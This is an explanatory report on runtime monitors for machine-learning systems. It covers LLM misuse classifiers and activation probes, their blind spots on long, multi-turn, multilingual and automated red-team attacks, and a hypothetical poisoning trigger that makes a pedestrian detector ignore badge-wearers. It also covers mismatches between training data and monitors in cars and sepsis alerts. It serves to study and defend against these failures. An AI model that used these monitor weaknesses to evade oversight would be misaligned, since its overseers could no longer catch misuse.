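GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which share a tokenizer, show the effect of mismatched data. GPT-NeoX's developers trained it on the same collection of text they had used to build the tokenizer, while OLMo's developers reused the tokenizer but trained on different text. Land and Bartolo tested 993 tokens in each model and confirmed that 10 were under-trained in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. Some tokens can be under-trained even when the data match, because byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces of longer tokens. GPT-2's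 vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", for example, which hardly ever occurs except as part of "TheNitromeFan". A small amount of text can also be enough to create a token. Several tokens in the StarCoder2 vocabulary come from a single document.

OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their rankings with actual token counts. The rankings matched the counts closely, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. A model's weights can therefore reveal something about data that its developers never described, but only to someone who knows how the model was trained. An earlier version of OLMo had no weight decay, so the length of its input embeddings was not a usable sign of how often a token had occurred. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the published weights of *gpt-oss* to argue that GPT-5, which shares most of its vocabulary with *gpt-oss*,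 learned from phrases found on adult websites. One reader objected that many factors affect the size of an embedding, and asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the training details the argument depends on.

The vocabulary dates from GPT-4o. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined its Chinese tokens of more than two characters and classed 773 of them (46.6%) as undesirable or useless. Most came from gambling and pornography websites. GPT-4o could repeat 96% of ordinary Chinese tokens but only 54% of these, and it could explain 88% of the ordinary tokens but only 44% of these. GPT-4-turbo, which has an older vocabulary without such tokens, repeated all of the same phrases and explained 72% of them. The problem therefore comes mainly from encoding the phrase as a single token, since a model that receives it in smaller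 pieces does much better.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that these tokens were common in pretraining but absent from later stages. If so, they are in distribution for pretraining but out of distribution for the later stages, and a monitor that counted them in the pretraining corpus would not flag them. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on a news page in a public web corpus that contains one gambling phrase 67 times. The page shows that such text gets into training collections, but not what OpenAI did with it.

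The problem persists in current models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of it in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In their own tests, Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one of three tasks (repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters) on 17.2% of its tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B did so on 11.9%. These rates are far above the 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary that Land and Bartolo typically found, but the tests differ. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, so many of the failures may be unrelated to a lack of training.

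A monitor can check each input token against a list of faulty tokens, without a score or threshold. Tang and colleagues replace each listed token with other tokens that spell the same text. Before the replacement, one model responded to "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, by describing a game about building forts. Afterward, it gave a relevant answer. Across ten models, the replacements repaired 85% of the faulty tokens on average and caused no new failures among normal ones.

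They had first tried deleting the merge rules that create faulty tokens, which did more harm than good. The tokenizer needs the faulty token "rastructure" to build the normal token "Infrastructure", so deleting its rule also broke the longer word. In Llama, deleting the rules repaired 37% of the faulty tokens but broke nearly 10% of the normal ones. The best replacement varies by model, so developers have to test candidates on each one.

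### Classifiers trained on written categories

Neither kind of monitor described so far would recognise a dangerous request, because such a request may consist entirely of common words, and most odd prompts are harmless. To detect misuse, developers train a classifier on labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations, so its coverage depends on those examples rather than on the language model's training data.

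In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generate training examples from written rules. The Anthropic team first lists categories of forbidden content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translates and paraphrases these examples, then adds simulated attacks and harmless conversations collected from contractors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier, also starts from written rules, which its developers finalize before generating any data. For each subject, the rules specify both harmful uses and legitimate ones, such as journalism and support for victims.

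The pedestrian detector's examples had to take the place of a specification. Here the specification comes first, so developers can count the examples in each category and generate more where there are too few. But a list of subjects covers only one attribute, so developers can't tell from it whether the examples include long documents, conversations with many turns or less common languages, unless somebody records these as well.

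Anthropic sets the thresholds on different data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adjusted two classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. On Anthropic's own traffic, both systems refused less than 0.1%, but one refused almost twice as much as the other (0.073% compared with 0.038%). A public dataset is a reasonable place to start, but measuring how often users will be refused requires the service's own traffic.

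The newest system in that work combines a classifier with a probe that reads the guarded model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It watches every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier. The final score for these conversations is

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

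The probe's threshold can be loose because crossing it triggers a second check instead of a refusal. The probe and the second check together also catch more attacks than either does alone. Both were trained on the same examples, but their scores agree less than those of two separate language models, presumably because the probe uses different information. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

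Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack their systems. The attacks exposed one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system (0.005 per thousand), compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest (0.019 per thousand). A single finding is weak evidence of a difference, because the newest system's true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, even if the attempts were independent. No attacker found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions, which is stronger evidence.

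### From short inputs to long ones

A probe can fail badly when inputs differ from its training examples in a way that seems unrelated to harm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts inputs of about a million. Their long test prompts with ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code.

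They chose each probe's threshold τ to minimise a weighted error on a validation set, which also contained only short prompts:

loss(τ) = (50 · *F*(τ) + 5 · *M*(τ)) / 55

Here *F* is the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and *M* is the share of attacks the probe misses. One percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten points of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

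The table gives error rates in per cent. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the whole prompt and classified it without a probe.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, long examples added | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
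| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| Highest-scoring window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 100-token request has only one nine-thousandth of the weight in that average, so the probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but there were so many ordinary tokens that their combined weight was still far greater than the request's.

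Using only the highest token scores causes the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a misleadingly high score. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result:

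score = maxₜ ( Σⱼ *αⱼvⱼ* / Σⱼ *αⱼ* ),  *j* = *t* − 9, …, *t*

where *vⱼ* is the score of token *j* and *αⱼ* its learned weight. Averaging over a window smooths out single stray tokens, while taking the highest window keeps a short request from disappearing in a long document. This probe missed only 3% of long attacks without any long training examples. Adding long examples to an ordinary attention probe worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

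The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of attacks produced by automated red-teaming, in which a model generates attacks to test the defences. Its overall result is slightly optimistic because Kramár and colleagues selected it after comparing the candidates on the test data. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the margins of error are wide.

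A simple record of prompt lengths would have revealed the gap in advance, but only tests on long prompts could show which way each probe would fail.

### Other languages

A classifier's training examples may also differ from its traffic in language. *CREST* (2025) describes a safety classifier for 100 languages whose training data covers only 13. Its developers grouped similar languages, chose one or two with plenty of text from each group, and machine-translated their training examples into those languages. For the other 87, the classifier relies on what the underlying language model learned about their similarity to the 13. Those 87 languages are out of distribution for the classifier's own training, but not necessarily for the underlying model's pretraining.

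Safety does not always get worse as a language becomes rarer in the training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of them were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training text. The study measured the models' own responses rather than separate classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about monitors. It is still a good reason to test monitors in a language rather than rely on how much text in that language the training data contained. Severe mistranslations distorted some of the study's results, and the same could happen with any classifier whose examples come from machine translation.

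An overall refusal rate can hide failures in a single language. If a classifier gave every Swahili conversation a low score, a separate threshold set on harmless Swahili conversations would restore the usual false-alarm rate, but it would not show whether harmful ones score any higher. To find out, developers need labelled examples of both harmful and harmless Swahili conversations, preferably checked by native speakers.

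### How filtering pretraining data affects monitors

Developers often remove toxic or dangerous text before pretraining. This may make probes less effective, because a probe can detect a concept only if the model's activations distinguish it from others. A model trained on very little toxic text may not represent toxicity clearly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, first studied this in a tiny artificial model that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. With more features than dimensions, some of the directions that represent them must overlap. They measured the overlap of feature *i* as

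*eᵢ* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|

where *vᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means that the feature is separate from all others, and a value of 1 that it shares a direction with another. When a feature was rare in the training data, its overlap was high, and it fell towards that of the other features as examples were added.

They then trained versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% across versions. For each of the model's attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens), they trained a probe to tell toxic from harmless statements. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18).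 More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters more in practice because developers can choose the best heads.

The added 4chan text made the model more toxic without steering. But when Li and colleagues steered the model away from toxicity by adjusting its most informative heads during use, moderate amounts of 4chan text led to less toxic output than clean data alone. Larger amounts reduced this benefit.

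The result supports keeping some toxic text, but it is limited evidence for decisions about monitors. The average gain in accuracy is small, the model is tiny by current standards, and the team trained only two copies for each mixture. Toxicity is also a special case, because being able to recognise an insult doesn't make a model much more dangerous. But a model that has learned how to make a pathogen more harmful can pass that knowledge on whenever its monitor misses a request.

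That difference is the main argument for filtering dangerous material. OpenAI removed text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data of *gpt-oss*, using filters it had developed for GPT-4o. Users can run *gpt-oss* without a monitor, so a slightly better probe would provide little protection. The choice is less clear for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Filtering limits the harm when an alarm fails, but it may also make alarms fail more often, and the experiment with 4chan text does not show how large that effect would be for biology. Filtering also cannot remove hazardous documents that users paste into a prompt. The model can work from such a document directly, while the probe has to rely on features that the model may have learned poorly.

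A separate classifier partly avoids this conflict. It reads the conversation instead of the guarded model's activations, so developers can filter the guarded model's training data without filtering the classifier's. The classifier still needs a base model with enough knowledge of the subject to recognise it, and Sharma and colleagues' method also needs a model that can write realistic harmful examples. The dangerous knowledge therefore remains in these models, which the public cannot query directly but the developer has to protect from theft and misuse.

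## What goes wrong when data and monitors are specified separately

Removing toxic text from a language model's training data can weaken the probe that monitors the model, and the team building the probe may not know the text was removed. Any monitor can have this problem when one team chooses the training data and another decides what the monitor accepts. Even if both teams do their jobs well, the system can still be unsafe because nobody has checked whether their decisions are compatible.

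### Eight cases

Whether the training data and the monitor fit together can be checked by asking if the declared domain includes an input, if the training data covers it, and if the monitor accepts it. Hodge and colleagues map the first two boundaries. On their map, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a car developed for Europe, while the rare sign mentioned earlier lies inside the domain but outside what the model covers. Adding the monitor's decision gives eight cases. The teams must agree on a minimum number of examples before they can tell whether an input is covered.

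| Case | In declared domain? | Covered by training data? | Accepted by monitor? | Result | Images (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sound use | 9,340 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Needless rejection | 60 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Silent extrapolation | 370 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Sound rejection | 30 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Undeclared use | 8 |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Sound rejection | 32 |
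| 7 | No | No | Yes | Silent extrapolation | 2 |
| 8 | No | No | No | Sound rejection | 158 |

Suppose the company declares that its pedestrian detector is meant for city streets by day and night, in dry weather and rain. As before, its training data lacks rainy nights, but it now also includes some old motorway footage. The monitor can reasonably accept a dry city street at noon, although the detector may still make a mistake there. Rejecting that scene would be unnecessary.

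The company's declared domain includes rainy nights, but its training data does not support them. If the monitor accepts a rainy-night image, the detector extrapolates to conditions it never learned, and nobody gets a warning. This is the most dangerous case, because the declaration gives drivers a reason to trust the system. If the monitor rejects the image, the car is safer, but the company still has to collect rainy-night images or remove rainy nights from the declared domain.

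The detector may work well on a motorway, but nobody has analysed the hazards of using it at motorway speeds, so the monitor should reject motorway images. A monitor built from all the training data may accept them. This is a realistic risk, since 36% of the images in the runway dataset described earlier lay outside the declared domain. The monitor should also reject snow, which is outside both the domain and the data. Accepting it would be another case of silent extrapolation.

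### Two teams that meet their targets

The last column of the table gives invented counts for 10,000 images from a trial, of which 9,800 lie inside the declared domain and 200 outside. The data team has to cover at least 95% of the images inside the domain, and it covers 9,400 (95.9%). The monitor team may reject at most 1% of the images inside the domain and has to reject at least 95% of those outside. It rejects 90 of the 9,800 (0.9%) and 190 of the 200 (95%), so both teams report success.

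The 400 uncovered images inside the domain all show rainy nights, and the monitor accepts 370 of them. If the detector is wrong on 1% of covered images and 20% of uncovered ones, it is wrong on 74 of those 370. If the company allows errors on 2% of accepted images in any declared condition, the error rate on rainy nights is ten times the limit. Checking only the overall error rate would miss this, because the detector is wrong on about 168 of all 9,720 accepted images, or 1.7%.

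The targets themselves made this likely. If a share *u* of the images inside the domain is uncovered, and the monitor rejects at most a share *r* of the images inside the domain, then

share of silent extrapolation inside the domain ≥ *u* − *r*

If the data team only just reaches 95% coverage and the monitor team keeps to its 1% limit, the model will therefore silently extrapolate on at least 4% of these images. Correct rejections also count as mistakes under the monitor team's limit. A monitor that rejected all 400 rainy-night images, along with the same 60 covered ones, would reject 4.7% of the images inside the domain and exceed the limit.

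The monitor team treated every image inside the declared domain as acceptable because nobody had told it which ones the training data didn't cover. With that information, it could have measured false alarms on the 9,400 covered images, where the rate is 0.6%. It could also have measured detection on all 560 uncovered images, of which the monitor accepts 372, or 66%.

Pressure to reduce false alarms can have a similar effect in practice. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks which changes the company made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the system detected fewer real hazards as a result. The letter contains no findings on either point.

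The two teams could have found the problem with little effort by answering the three questions together for a random sample of 200 trial images. About seven of those images would have been cases of silent extrapolation, and the chance of finding none is about one in 2,000. The sample has to come from the conditions of use, because a sample of training images would contain no rainy nights.

### One word with two definitions

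Teams can agree that the data covers "night" and "rain" but mean different things by both words. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), which tests pedestrian detectors for fairness, counts dawn and dusk as "day time", whereas a monitor that uses sunset times would count dusk as night. Its annotators also left 1,856 images without a weather label, because neither they nor an arbitrator could judge the weather accurately.

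According to *Semantic-Drive* (2025), driving datasets mostly record rain as present or absent, although heavy rain and mist affect sensor range differently. If the data team's rainy images all show drizzle but the monitor team reads only that rain is covered, the monitor will accept a downpour. In its letter, NHTSA instead defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may clear darkness. By that definition, the same shower can count as reduced visibility for a car with worn wipers but not for a car with good ones.

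The errors in a label also depend on its source. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) warns that historical weather data from meteorological models may not match the conditions the vehicle met. Automatic image taggers have other faults. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tested three vision-language models on 800 labelled frames from northern Europe. One model tagged 53 of 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of those it also tagged the road as snow-covered. The dataset's label apparently described the weather, while the model was responding to snow on the ground.

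All three models recognised light fog at night in only 4% to 9% of frames. If the data team uses the tagger to describe the training images, the record will contain almost no light fog at night, and a monitor based on that record may reject such scenes needlessly. If the tagger runs in the car as a monitor, it will miss most light fog at night, even when the training data has none.

Hospitals use several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a warning model from Epic, a maker of medical-record software, on 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of the visits under the definition used to train the model, and in 1.2% and 2.0% under two others. The model's precision, summarized across thresholds, was 0.24 under the training definition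 and 0.16 and 0.11 under the other two.

Part of that difference reflects how rare sepsis is under each definition. The study shows that a hospital could judge the same alerts quite differently depending on the definition it chose, but it does not describe an accident in which two teams used different definitions.

### Different numbers from the same input

Teams can agree on every definition and still feed different numbers to the model and the monitor. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 is hot in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit, but both temperatures are plausible, so a range check raises no alarm.

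Image processing can cause a similar mismatch. Suppose night scenes are dark in the training images, but the car's camera software brightens them before the monitor measures brightness. The monitor then accepts a dark street as an ordinary daytime one. If the training images were brightened and the car's images are not, the monitor rejects night scenes that the detector could have handled.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model that predicted intensive-care deaths from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the data-management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded even the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers traced the drop to this change and corrected it by modifying the model's inputs.

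They also cite insurance data on more than 18 million adults from the period when US medicine changed its diagnostic codes. The new codes immediately shifted the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories by more than 20%. Both examples concern predictive models and their data rather than monitors, but the same changes would affect a monitor that compares new records with old ones.

### Reference data that the model did not learn from

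The monitor team may compute its statistics from a different version of the dataset than the one used for training. Suppose that, in the opening example, the monitor team computes its statistics from all 100,000 images, and the data team then drops the 3,000 night images because their labels are poor. With the brightness threshold of 0.99, the monitor still accepts about two thirds of night scenes, but the detector has now been trained on no night images.

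Cleaning the monitor's data causes the opposite error. If the monitor team removes night images because they look like faulty recordings, but the detector trains on them, the monitor will reject nearly every night scene. Retraining can create either mismatch, even if the datasets matched at first. Public accident reports rarely describe datasets in enough detail to show whether these mismatches have caused harm.

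### Faulty examples that count as normal

Matching datasets do not protect a model if both contain the same faults. Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* recounts an outage from the Google data-validation paper discussed earlier. A model was trained every day on the previous day's queries. A program that fetched one data value began to fail for some queries and returned the error code −1. Because −1 was also a permitted value, nothing looked wrong. The next day's training data included the error codes, so the model learned from them and performed worse on the affected queries.

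The Google paper attributes part of the difficulty to divided ownership. The people running the model did not control the program that generated the data and could see its faults only through side effects, such as −1 becoming more common. Comparing the data with earlier data would have shown that −1 was the value whose frequency had changed most. The paper does not mention a monitor that took its reference statistics from the corrupted data, but such a monitor would presumably have treated −1 as normal.

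A small number of faulty examples can also hide unusual inputs that have nothing to do with the original fault. Suppose a share ε of the stored readings has the same faulty value, at a distance Δ from the mean of the good readings, which have variance σ². The variance of all the readings is

(1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

If 1% of the readings are faulty and lie ten standard deviations from the mean, the variance almost doubles and the standard deviation rises by 41%. A new input four standard deviations from the original mean now appears to be less than three away, so a monitor with its limit at three accepts an input it would have rejected without the faulty readings.

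An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Suppose someone adds training images of pedestrians wearing a particular badge and labels the images as containing no people. The detector may learn to ignore anyone with the badge. A novelty monitor built from the same images is unlikely to raise an alarm, because the badge is common in them.

### Gaps shared by the model and the monitor

The effect of a gap in the training data depends on the kind of monitor. A novelty monitor can benefit when the training images contain no glare, because glare then looks unfamiliar. It loses this advantage if it relies on the detector's internal features and the detector never learned to represent glare. A monitor trained to recognise poor visibility needs examples of glare, so if its images came from the same collection as the detector's, it may fail exactly where the detector does.

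This makes the monitor's test results too optimistic. Suppose the detector makes 100 errors, and tests suggest that the monitor catches 95% of errors. If 40 of the errors in use occur in glare that neither component learned to recognise, the monitor catches none of those and about 57 of the other 60. It therefore misses about 43 errors instead of the expected five.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla includes crashes in which both the driving software and the visibility monitor failed. Tesla introduced the monitor when it began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in conditions similar to those it was already examining. In each of them, the monitor did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver in time, and the driving software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

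The findings do not establish why both failed. Gaps in the training data are one possible explanation, but glare or dust may also have left too little information in the camera images for any software to use. According to Tesla's own analysis, an update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had listed, which suggests that the images in those three may have contained usable signs of poor visibility. Tesla also reported that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported.

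The first version of Epic's sepsis model, which monitored patients rather than another model, had a comparable weakness. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that its accuracy was no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which would make it least useful for the patients whom doctors had overlooked.

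The second version does better by this measure. Dutta and colleagues excluded predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics and found no loss of accuracy under the definition used in training. But when they excluded predictions made after the first order for a lactic acid test, another sign of suspicion, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

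The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the first version in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts, which they say arose because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients. Fever had become a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis because COVID-19 causes it too. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision, so the account is first-hand.

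In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at Michigan and elsewhere, using the same threshold throughout. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

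Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a larger share of very ill patients. This could explain the higher percentage, but not the rise in the total number of alerts. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, and some of the new patients were seriously ill, so the alert counts are consistent with Finlayson and colleagues' explanation but do not prove it.

The case is evidence that a fixed threshold can fail when the population changes. The data and the alert could have been well matched before the pandemic, so the case isn't evidence that two teams had specified them inconsistently.

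A vendor's threshold can also perform poorly without a pandemic. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the recommended threshold on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and its median warning time was zero minutes. The study does not show how much of this poor performance came from the threshold and how much from the model.

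The second version's performance still varies by location. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROC values between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems and recommends that each institution test the model locally. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 hospital visits from their own institution, then tested it for almost six months without showing its predictions to clinicians.

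### Checks before deployment

Each mechanism calls for a different check and requires information from both teams.

| Possible fault | Check | Data team shares | Monitor team shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | Both teams label the same few hundred inputs separately and compare the answers | Written definitions with measurable limits, and the source of each label | The sensor and rule used to recognise each condition |
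| Different preprocessing | Run the same raw files through the training code and the deployed code and compare every value | Preprocessing code, units and software versions | Deployed code and a sample of logged inputs |
| Mismatched reference data | Compare the list of training files with the list behind the monitor's statistics | Final file list and the reason for each removal | File list and any further cleaning |
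| Faulty or poisoned examples | Insert known faults, and inspect the examples that most affect the limits | Error codes and the origin of each batch | The examples that most affect the statistics |
| Shared gaps | Test the model and monitor together on independently collected examples of conditions missing from the data | Missing and thinly covered conditions | The monitor's own training data and the errors it missed |
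| Changed population | Run the system silently on local cases and compare alert rates and outcomes by group | Description of the training population | Threshold, alert counts and confirmed outcomes |

Google runs a version of the preprocessing check continuously. According to Colyer, Google's system logs a sample of the inputs that deployed models receive, matches them with the corresponding training records and compares each value. This can reveal differences that barely change the overall distribution.

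Poisoned examples are harder to find because inserting known faults does not reveal a trigger that only the attacker knows. Teams can reduce the risk by building the monitor's reference statistics from data the attacker could not have altered, provided those data cover the same conditions as the training data.

Tests for shared gaps also depend on somebody thinking of the missing condition. A list of crashes and near misses can help, but only if the company labels them consistently. The monitor team should also state the monitor's known limitations. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any reduced-visibility conditions that its system cannot recognise.

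## Who is responsible for keeping data and monitors matched

The checks in that table depend on two teams sharing what they know, so someone has to make sure they do. Two interview studies, mostly with engineers who work on vehicles, describe why the information is often missing. Neither compares ways of assigning this responsibility, and current rules largely let companies decide.

### Ten interviews about data and monitors

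Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten people, including the practitioner who asked how much of the data should be in darkness. Eight worked at five companies, in businesses ranging from cars and automated driving to telecommunication networks and industrial cameras. The other two were academic researchers who had also worked in industry. Heyn and colleagues sorted 117 statements about training data and 77 about monitors into 17 challenges in six groups.

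| Group | Challenges | What they make hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of explainability | No access to the model's inner states; no account of how it fails; protection of trade secrets | Monitors |
| Missing conditions for runtime checks | Unclear metrics and limits; unclear meaning of the model's confidence | Monitors |
| Missing guidelines for data selection | Selection disconnected from requirements; undocumented habits; no criteria for completeness; no measure of variety | Data and monitors |
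| Overhead of monitoring | Limited computing power; tight timing; fewer correct detections | Monitors |
| Unclear design domain | A domain that depends on the available data; uncertain context of use | Data |
| Unsuitable safety standards | Focus on process; no guidance on probabilistic software faults; safety arguments that rest on the monitor alone | Data and monitors |

In *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis and examined how the challenges are connected. One connection runs from missing data-selection guidelines to the inability to define runtime checks. Six interviewees said that nobody had specified how varied or complete the data should be. One was told to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. A company in this position has no limit on rain or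 darkness to give its monitor team. If it required training images to have a minimum brightness, the monitor could check for that minimum too.

This connection is plausible, but Heyn and colleagues inferred it by comparing statements. The two supporting quotations they list come from different speakers. One speaker asks whether a good measure of variety exists, the other asks which confidence score is high enough, and neither mentions a link between the two.

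Supplier secrecy adds to the difficulty. Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs, and one said a supplier had refused to share all the details. Heyn and colleagues argue that such secrecy can also hide the training data, which makes failures harder to analyse. They recommend less restrictive protection of trade secrets, but knew of no study that had measured how secrecy affects monitoring.

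Another interviewee objected that companies had moved safety "from the model to the monitor" and wanted the model and monitor to provide it together. Heyn and colleagues agree, and recommend dividing the safety requirements between them. Suppose a company allows its pedestrian detector and monitor together to miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the monitor catches 60% of the detector's misses, the detector may miss up to 2.5 in 1,000, and the training data must be good enough to achieve that. If the monitor catches only 20%, together they miss two in 1,000, twice the limit. The division therefore works only if the detector and monitor teams use the same, correct catch rate.

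To keep such decisions consistent, Heyn and colleagues propose *correspondence rules*. Engineers describe a large system through several views, such as separate diagrams of the data pipeline and the software components. A correspondence rule states how two views must agree. For the pedestrian detector, a rule between the data pipeline and the monitor could be that the monitor accepts a condition only if the current training set has at least 1,000 images of it. Deleting the night images would then break a written rule. Heyn and colleagues left building and testing such designs to later work.

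They asked six people at a meeting of a related research project to rate seven implications for research and five recommendations. All six agreed that engineers need better criteria for variety and better ways to find conditions for runtime checks. One person disagreed with loosening the protection of trade secrets, and three were neutral about dividing safety between model and monitor. The proposals seem sensible to a few specialists, which is weak evidence that they work.

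The interview sample is also small and uneven. Contacts at the companies helped choose the interviewees, and one test engineer supplied seven of the 16 numbered quotations, including the one about the secretive supplier. The study is more useful as a list of problems than as a measure of how common they are.

### Requirements that fall behind the model

Requirements can also go out of date. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) use *requirements debt* to mean incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that hinder later development. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who worked on vehicle perception systems.

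They describe several ways this debt builds up. After retraining, a model may no longer behave as documented. Updates can arrive faster than engineers can test them. A new camera or laser scanner changes the resolution or range of the incoming data, so any model that combines sensors needs recalibration, and postponing this leaves the model mismatched with its inputs. Local rules also add versions to maintain, since some countries now adapt the European crash-test programme's tests to their own needs.

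One interviewee's main requirement was that a more important improvement elsewhere must justify any loss of performance. This rule is reasonable for a model but can undermine its monitor. Suppose a retrained pedestrian detector improves at dusk and gets worse on wet roads. Its average score rises, so the company releases it. If nobody updates the monitor's requirements, the monitor will still treat wet roads as a condition the detector handles well.

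Saeeda and Abraham say the debt arises mainly because models change faster than the work on requirements. They suggest keeping a register of overdue tests and recording which versions of the data, model and requirements belong together. They also blame fragmented ownership and unclear accountability, but none of the interview quotations they print describes who owned what. They did not measure the debt or test the register.

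### Four ways to assign the work

The simplest arrangement is for the team that builds the model to own the monitor too. It knows which images it removed, which labels it distrusts, and when retraining has changed the features, so it is the team least likely to compute reference statistics from the wrong files. However, its mistakes about the data, such as assuming that drizzle represents all rain, will affect both the model and the monitor, and tests drawn from the same images will not reveal them. The team may also prefer a high alarm threshold, because every alarm makes its model look less useful.

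An independent safety team can question those beliefs, collect its own test images and set the threshold based on the harm a missed alarm would cause. Its weakness is that it doesn't know what the training data contained. In the earlier example, the team whose monitor accepted 370 of 400 unsupported rainy-night images was independent in this sense.

A separate safety team also adds little if all its information comes from the data team. It needs both the data team's record and its own field tests. Suppose the training data has 100 gaps and the data team knows of 70. A safety team that only reads the record knows of the same 70. If it also runs field tests that reveal half of the gaps the data team knows about and half of those it doesn't, the two teams together know of 85. With field tests but no access to the record, the safety team would know of only 50.

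A third possibility is that one person or group could hold the specifications for both data and monitor. This owner could notice that a target of 95% coverage conflicts with a limit of 1% on rejections, and could then order more data, narrow the declared domain or accept more rejections. Neither team has the authority to make that choice alone. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, similarly argue that defining an operating domain requires system engineers as well as data scientists. The owner might, however, work from documents that describe an outdated model, or delay every release while catching up.

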